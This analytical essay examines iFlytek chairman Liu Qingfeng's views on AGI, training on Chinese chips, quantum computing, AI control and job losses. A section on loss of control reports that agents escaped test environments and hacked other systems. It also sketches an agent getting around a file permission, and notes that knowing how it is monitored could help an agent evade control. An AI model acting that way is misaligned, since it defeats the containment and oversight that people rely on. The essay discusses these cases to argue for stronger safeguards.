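The gap is also wider for some kinds of work. In August 2026 iFlytek admitted that it was about five times behind Nvidia's H200 chip in training for code, complex agents and contexts of more than 256,000 tokens. Liu said this had made the company look somewhat absent from the market's enthusiasm for code and agents. He also said at least 90% of uses in schools, hospitals, cars and state companies don't need such long contexts. That may well be true of his customers today, but an agent that works on one problem for days does need them, and such agents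 are closer to general AI than software that marks homework.

In October iFlytek reported that it had made long-context training about four times as efficient. That would shrink the fivefold gap to about 1.25 times if the two figures measured the same thing, but Liu didn't claim this. At the launch of X2.6 that month, he said Chinese chips were still a generation behind Nvidia's, according to National Business Daily.

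Liu wants to get round the problem by building smaller models. He wants 60% of AI work to run on the user's phone or computer, 30% to use the device and the cloud together, and 10% to run only in the cloud. Chinese chips are good enough to train models for devices, so he thinks iFlytek can compete there on nearly equal terms. He also said its cloud models would not be very large. This plan makes commercial sense, but it is an odd way to pursue general AI if Liu is right that size and data have driven recent progress.

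### Is self-reliance worth the delay?

By Liu's own figures, self-reliance slows research, so he has to show that the delay is worth it. His views on training both support and weaken his case. If methods have stopped changing much, iFlytek will rarely have to spend another half a year adapting a new one. But if progress now comes from scale, the company has chosen to work at a disadvantage in the most important factor.

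Events so far don't support the claim that China can keep the initiative only by training on its own chips. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the model behind R1, and Liu himself told China Daily that Alibaba's open Qwen models have won significant influence abroad. His argument is stronger if training on Chinese chips is treated as insurance. Companies that rely on Nvidia could lose access to new chips, and China would then need people who already knew how to train large models without Nvidia's, because nobody can build up that experience in a few weeks. But the country doesn't need every laboratory to pay for this insurance, and iFlytek's shareholders bear much of the cost while the benefit goes largely to others. Research and development took 26% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about 20% before, according to Times Weekly.

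The disadvantage would be temporary if Chinese chips caught up. Liu predicted in October 2026 that they would match the best chips within two years, but that looks optimistic. According to 唐辰同学, Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches 65% to 85% of the overall performance of Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip. Nvidia has released faster chips since then and will release more by October 2028, so Chinese makers would have to improve much faster than Nvidia for two years.

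The forecast would be easier to meet if Liu meant whole systems rather than single chips, because Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, though this uses more electricity. He did better with a narrower forecast in April, when he expected results on long contexts by October, and iFlytek duly reported them. Those results depended on software that his engineers and Huawei's could write themselves, while parity in chips also depends on factories that neither he nor iFlytek controls.

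### A national plan for general AI

Liu made a case for state funding to the National People's Congress in March 2024. According to Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024), he proposed a national plan to narrow the gap with the United States in general AI platforms and to fill gaps in China's 2017 AI plan. The main measure of the nine he proposed was a set of special projects over five years for computing power, data and algorithms. Others included local government support for research, policies to bring large models into manufacturing, cooperation on multilingual models with Belt and Road countries, and an ecosystem around Chinese-made models.

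The English report uses "AGI" throughout, but nearly all the measures it describes concern developing and using large language models. Liu also had a financial interest in the outcome. In 2025 iFlytek recorded 636 million yuan in government grants outside its regular income, compared with a net profit of 839 million yuan.

The government doesn't appear to have adopted a separate plan for general AI. It went ahead with AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, which the State Council set out in more detail in 2025. AI Plus overlaps with what Liu wanted for industry, but the government announced it at the same session of the congress, so his proposal can't have caused it. The draft national plan for 2026 to 2030 included a study of very large computing clusters, China Securities Journal reports. That is closer to the first of his special projects, though many others were asking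 for it too.

By March 2026 Liu's emphasis had moved from building models to using them. He told the same newspaper that iFlytek's models already performed at expert level in education, medicine and other fields. He therefore proposed standards for AI family doctors, AI in basic public health services, a national project on rare diseases, and AI courses at every level of education. He also wanted subsidised computing and software for one-person companies, and his top proposal that year was on social protection. None of these proposals would make a model more general, but they make sense if Liu thinks that the technology is already good enough to change society and that institutions now lag behind it.

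### The turn to quantum computing

A month later Liu made a much more speculative proposal. On 22 April 2026 iFlytek and Liangyi Wanxiang (两仪万象), a quantum computing company from Tsinghua University, launched a joint venture to combine AI with quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, unlike the bits of an ordinary computer, which are always one or the other. This lets it solve certain problems in far fewer steps.

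Liu starts from growth in demand for computing power. China's daily use of tokens rose about 1,400-fold, from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. 张 (2026) quotes him as saying that the theoretical limit of demand is at least ten thousand times what the Earth's chips and energy can now supply. He calls quantum computing the most feasible way past this supply limit. He also told China Securities Journal that iFlytek had "long suffered" over computing power, and that quantum research doesn't depend on the advanced chips that China struggles to get.

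His dates have moved closer over the year:

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Quantum computing with AI could become an important support for the next generation of general AI within ten years | By 2036 |
| 29 April | A disruptive breakthrough is possible in the next five years | By 2031 |
| 22 October | Computing power could grow thousands or tens of thousands of times, if quantum computing joins current training methods in three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |

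The second row comes from a headline in National Business Daily. The three claims don't strictly contradict each other, since a breakthrough could come years before anybody can use it, and the last claim is only conditional. But in April Liu and his partner, the Tsinghua physicist Zhai Hui, had also said that drawing up a timetable would hold back innovation.

The demand figures don't quite match the proposed remedy, because token counts measure how much people use finished models, while Liu's October claim is about training. Quantum computers that sped up training would not by themselves make it cheaper to answer users' questions.

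Specialists see larger obstacles. In their review *量子人工智能* (2026), 杨君侠 and colleagues describe today's quantum computers as noisy and hard to calibrate and control. They also cover HHL, an algorithm for solving large sets of linear equations. An ordinary computer needs at least a billion steps to solve a billion equations, while HHL's running time grows roughly with the logarithm of that number, which is about 30. But loading a billion ordinary numbers into a quantum computer generally takes about a billion steps, and so does reading out a full answer. This could cancel the advantage for language models, which have to learn from enormous amounts of text.

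Quantum neural networks avoid some of that but have a problem called barren plateaus. They are trained by measuring which small changes improve the result, and in many of these networks the signal shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Its variance might be around a thousandth with 10 qubits and about a million-billionth with 50, so detecting it would take an impossible number of measurements. Researchers have ways to reduce the problem, and 杨君侠 and colleagues still consider combining AI and quantum computing promising. But none of these methods is known to make training a large language model thousands of times faster.

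The hardware is also a long way off. The Tsinghua team has trapped 10,064 atoms, which it hopes to use as qubits, beating the California Institute of Technology's record of 6,100. 新民晚报 (2026) says a general-purpose machine would need around a million qubits and fundamental advances in error correction. The industry is only now moving from small, specialised machines to using quantum processors alongside ordinary ones.

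So far, AI has mostly helped quantum computing rather than the reverse. The joint venture's first two results are an AI method for moving thousands of atoms into position and a decoder for correcting quantum errors. Only the last of its four research aims, new quantum algorithms for AI, would give Liu the computing power he is looking for.

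## When does he expect general AI, and what does he expect it to do?

Liu does not seem to have given a date for AGI, but he has forecast that within five to ten years, 10% to 20% of people could produce everything society needs today. He has been much bolder about jobs than about the technology, since people usually expect an effect that large only from AGI.

Liu gave no date for AGI in four of his longer public statements from 2026: a March interview with China Securities Journal, his September answers to students that 张 recorded, an October interview with National Business Daily, and a November piece on his views in People's Daily. He may have given one in a speech or investor briefing between 2023 and 2025. In 2019 he said only that AGI was a long way off.

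### An era, a long run and some dates

iFlytek's annual report for 2023 described an era of general AI as slowly opening. That isn't a forecast of AGI, because the Chinese phrase may mean only AI with many uses. Liu's remark in April 2026 that quantum computing might support the "next generation" of general AI within ten years fits the weaker meaning too, since it implies that a current generation already exists.

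He also likes to call AI a long run. In the 2023 report, the phrase referred to general AI itself. By October 2026 he was using it for society's adjustment to AI and for the effort to train models on Chinese chips, and Xinhua made it the title of an interview in November. The phrase suggests patience but doesn't specify a timeline.

Liu gives dates for narrower goals, such as equalling a named OpenAI model or closing the gap in chips, but not for his picture of everyday life with AI. He told China Securities Journal that AI would become an indispensable assistant for study, work, health and care in old age. It would be built into glasses, watches, desk lamps and household appliance controls, or into a robot that greets its owner at the door. A health assistant would take account of a person's habits, diet and family history. Most of this extends products that iFlytek and its competitors already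 sell, and none of it requires AGI.

### Bigger models or better methods?

Liu gave his fullest recent account of AI's progress to National Business Daily on 22 October 2026, just after OpenAI published 722 pieces of mathematical research by an internal model. He said AI had recently solved hundreds of research problems in mathematics, and that people probably hadn't expected it to progress so fast.

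He nevertheless saw no breakthrough in training methods over the past year, only larger models and more good data. He said a model does well in any field that has plenty of good data, and summed this up with a Chinese saying that roughly means enough brute force works miracles.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different account six weeks later. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for research.

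It is hard to tell the two apart from outside a laboratory. A rough way to think about it is:

effective computing = computing used × efficiency of the method

If a new model performs as if its developer had used 12 times as much computing as before, the developer may have used that much, or may have used only twice as much with a method six times as efficient. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. Anybody relying on such estimates would overestimate how much of the improvement came from scale.

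Some of the disagreement is probably about words. Researchers often count better data as part of algorithmic progress, while Liu lists it separately. Many small improvements can also add up to a large gain without a single breakthrough, and Liu was talking about one year while Kaplan was talking about several. But Kaplan's account deserves more weight because he can see a leading laboratory's own training records and Liu can't. If Kaplan is right, the months iFlytek spends adapting each new algorithm to Chinese chips set it back more than Liu's account implies.

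### Does loss of control require self-awareness?

In the same interview Liu discussed the worry that AI might become self-aware, rewrite its own code and escape human control completely. He said AI has no real self-awareness today. Engineers can make a robot imitate emotions, but they have no algorithm that could support real ones. He couldn't say whether self-awareness would appear later, perhaps just from making models bigger.

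That last concession weakens the argument about algorithms. If self-awareness could emerge from scale, nobody would need to design an algorithm for it, and the lack of one would prove little. Researchers also have no agreed test for self-awareness, so his claim that AI lacks it is plausible but hard to check.

Liu also argued that when an AI agent appears to change its own code, it is following a person's instructions inside a restricted environment, and that people have defined the limits of what it can do. Developers intend agents to work this way, but they don't always. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. European officials were reportedly questioning both companies about containment by mid-October, before Liu gave his interview.

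These cases show that a limit set by people may fail, which removes his main reason for reassurance. They don't refute his narrower claim that nothing yet supports fears of a *complete* loss of control, since a company may still be able to switch off an agent that has broken out of a test.

Self-awareness is a poor warning sign to wait for, because an AI agent could get around restrictions without it. Suppose a company gives an agent a task, but the agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. If training has rewarded finished tasks, the agent may have learned to look for a way around the restriction. It needs some skill and a flaw in the barrier, but not feelings or a sense of self. Information about its own situation, such as how the company monitors it, could make the agent harder to control, but a system can use such information without being conscious. Tsinghua AIR therefore proposes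 compulsory registration for systems above certain capability thresholds and immediate shutdown for any that cross a red line, neither of which depends on whether the system is aware of anything.

Liu's practical advice doesn't depend on it either. He told National Business Daily that somebody could use a very strong model to hack systems or steal a bank's secrets, and that governance had to keep up. The People's Daily piece adds that companies should decide in advance which data an AI may use, which actions a person must confirm, which judgements an expert must review and how to trace a fault. These rules are sensible for a hospital or an office, but if an agent can get round its permissions, they also need technical barriers that it can't get round.

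He still ranks loss of control below the future of work. Bill Gates, whose warnings National Business Daily cited as background to the interview, is more worried than Liu about both. In a conversation that 字母AI published in Chinese in November 2026, Gates agreed that today's models don't threaten humanity with extinction. But he said they had crossed dangerous thresholds in the past year, including possible use in bioterrorism, and that systems for monitoring them had to be in place within four years. On that view, governments can't wait until they have dealt with jobs to work on controlling AI.

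### Can a fifth of the people do all the work?

Liu's boldest forecast is about jobs. He told National Business Daily that in "perhaps five years, at most ten," 10% to 20% of people might be enough to produce everything we now need for production and daily life. That would be between 2031 and 2036. Lanjing News, a business outlet that joined a group interview with him the same day, reports the same figures.

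The word "now" matters because more people could stay in work if people come to want more than they do today, so Liu isn't necessarily predicting unemployment of 80% to 90%. He also didn't specify whether he meant 10% to 20% of workers or of everybody. China has about 1.4 billion people, of whom roughly 730 million work, so if he meant everybody, nearly twice as much work would be left. The table shows how long the working week would be if everybody now employed shared the remaining work, assuming a 40-hour week today.

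| Liu's 10–20% is a share of | Work left, compared with today | Shared working week |
|---|---|---|
| People now in work | 10–20% | 4–8 hours |
| The whole population | 19–38% | 8–15 hours |

On either reading, AI and machines would have to take over most physical work as well as most office work. Liu linked the forecast to progress in combining software with hardware. Yet according to 雪豹财经社, he said in the group interview that robots understand language perfectly well but still have lifeless expressions and unnatural movements. In March he had told China Securities Journal that robots needed to get better at understanding their surroundings and carrying out tasks. A machine that replaces a builder or a nurse needs far more than natural gestures, and factories would have to make millions of such machines.

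Mistakes are another obstacle. Liu said that all models, large or small, produce false content and that nobody can solve this at present. He added that the biggest difficulty in using them is that people can't tell whether the result is right. He proposes building a company's own knowledge and rules into the system and testing the output at every stage. He compared the standard to China's medical licensing exam, which candidates pass with 60 marks, not 100. But if checking a piece of work takes a person a quarter as long as doing it, people still have to supply 25% of the original labour. That is already above his range if he meant a share of today's workers. Machines would have to do most of the checking to reduce that share.

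A month before the forecast, Liu warned students against this kind of optimism. Some people now try to run a business alone, using a model to help with finance, research, sales and management. Liu told the students that 99.9% of these ventures would eventually fail, 张 reports. He may think the problem will be gone by the 2030s, but he hasn't explained how.

Even if the technology works, employers still have to adopt it. In October 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, cited a far lower forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to affect only about 5% of jobs within ten years, according to IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026). Acemoglu had reached a similar figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could take on about 20% of tasks and that automating about 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks.

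The first of those estimates now looks much too low, because it rests on what models could do in about 2023. The second is a bigger problem for Liu. For AI to remove 80% to 90% of today's work, it would have to be able to do at least about 90% of tasks, and employers would have to hand over about 90% of those. Both would have to happen by 2036, in hospitals and on farms as well as in software companies. Gates, who is concerned about jobs, thinks the transition may last several decades, with office work going first and manual work following once humanoid robots are good enough.

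Chinese policy may also slow it down. The day after Liu's interview, the State Council's general office issued employment guidance that aims to soften the replacement of workers by AI. It calls for careful control over how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt the technology. Zhang Bin, a member of China's main political advisory body, instead stresses new demand for labour, arguing in China Daily's *Market reforms key to tap AI job creation potential, says CPPCC member* (2026) that market reforms can develop new industries and jobs.

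Liu's record also gives some reason to doubt his jobs forecast, which depends at least as much on adoption as on technology. He has mostly met his technical deadlines, but he has been much too optimistic about how quickly AI would spread through his own business. According to 唐辰同学, in February 2021 he set iFlytek a revenue target of 100 billion yuan by the end of the 2021–2025 plan. Revenue in 2025 was a little over 27 billion. A large fall in the need for some kinds of office work by 2036 is quite plausible, but 10% to 20% for the whole economy looks too low.

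### Who would pay people not to work?

Liu's first remedy is a social safety net, which he told National Business Daily was his "No. 1 proposal" to the National People's Congress in March 2026. He said society would run into trouble without a guaranteed minimum. He didn't say in the interview how large the minimum should be or who would pay for it.

Liu's earlier proposal, which Sun describes in *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*, was more modest. He made it before a previous session, most likely the one in 2025. He wanted to pilot government-led insurance against unemployment caused by AI, with commercial insurers running it. Manufacturing regions would have an early-warning system, and companies using AI on a large scale would report how many jobs it had displaced and how they planned to find those workers new jobs.

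Insurance works when most people keep paying in. If one worker in ten loses a job, the other nine can support that person, but if eight do, each remaining worker has to support four others, and premiums from wages can't cover the cost. A safety net for everybody therefore suits his new forecast much better, but the money would have to come largely from the profits of automated production or from the state. iFlytek's customers, and perhaps iFlytek itself, would presumably be among those paying.

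He also suggested cutting the working week from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, which would leave 12 hours a week, or 30% of the current 40. That is about the right amount to share out the remaining work if his 10% to 20% referred to the whole population. If it referred only to workers, there still wouldn't be enough work for everyone. Sharing work is also harder than this calculation implies, because a redundant driver can't take over a surgeon's shifts.

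Liu's last idea was to pay people for things that don't count as work today, such as exercising every day or singing well. Good singers can already earn money if an audience will pay, but under his idea society would pay them even without an audience. A wage for exercise is close to a basic income with a condition attached. It might give people a routine and some sense of achievement, which Liu says he wants to preserve, but somebody would have to decide which activities deserve a wage. He thinks China may have the best chance of any country of managing all this because of the way it governs society, though he offered no comparison with other countries to support that.

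### How his dates compare with other people's

Other leaders in the field have been more willing to give a date for AGI. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, said at a conference in Paris in May 2024 that it was more than ten years away. He said this before the first reasoning models came out, so his estimate may be out of date. The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, told a Stanford audience in June 2026 that it might come within three years, according to 虎嗅's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026).

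| Who | When | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li | May 2024 | AGI | After May 2034 |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | June 2026 | AGI, possibly | By mid-2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Liu Qingfeng | October 2026 | 10–20% of people can meet today's needs | 2031 to 2036 |

Sohl-Dickstein argues from computing power. The amount used to train the largest models grew about ten-million-fold in a decade, or fivefold a year, and he thinks computing power could grow ten-thousand-fold between 2025 and 2030. Liu also believes scale has driven recent progress, so he could have made the same extrapolation. He may be reluctant to do so because his own company can't count on that growth, because hardly anybody foresaw the past year's pace in mathematics, or because a product is easier to promise than AGI.

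His forecast about jobs may still amount to a date for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If 10% to 20% of people could meet all of today's needs, machines would be doing most of today's economically valuable work. By that definition, Liu expects something very close to AGI between 2031 and 2036. It need not be AGI in Hassabis's stricter sense, because many specialised systems and robots might do the same work without any one of them matching a person in every ability.
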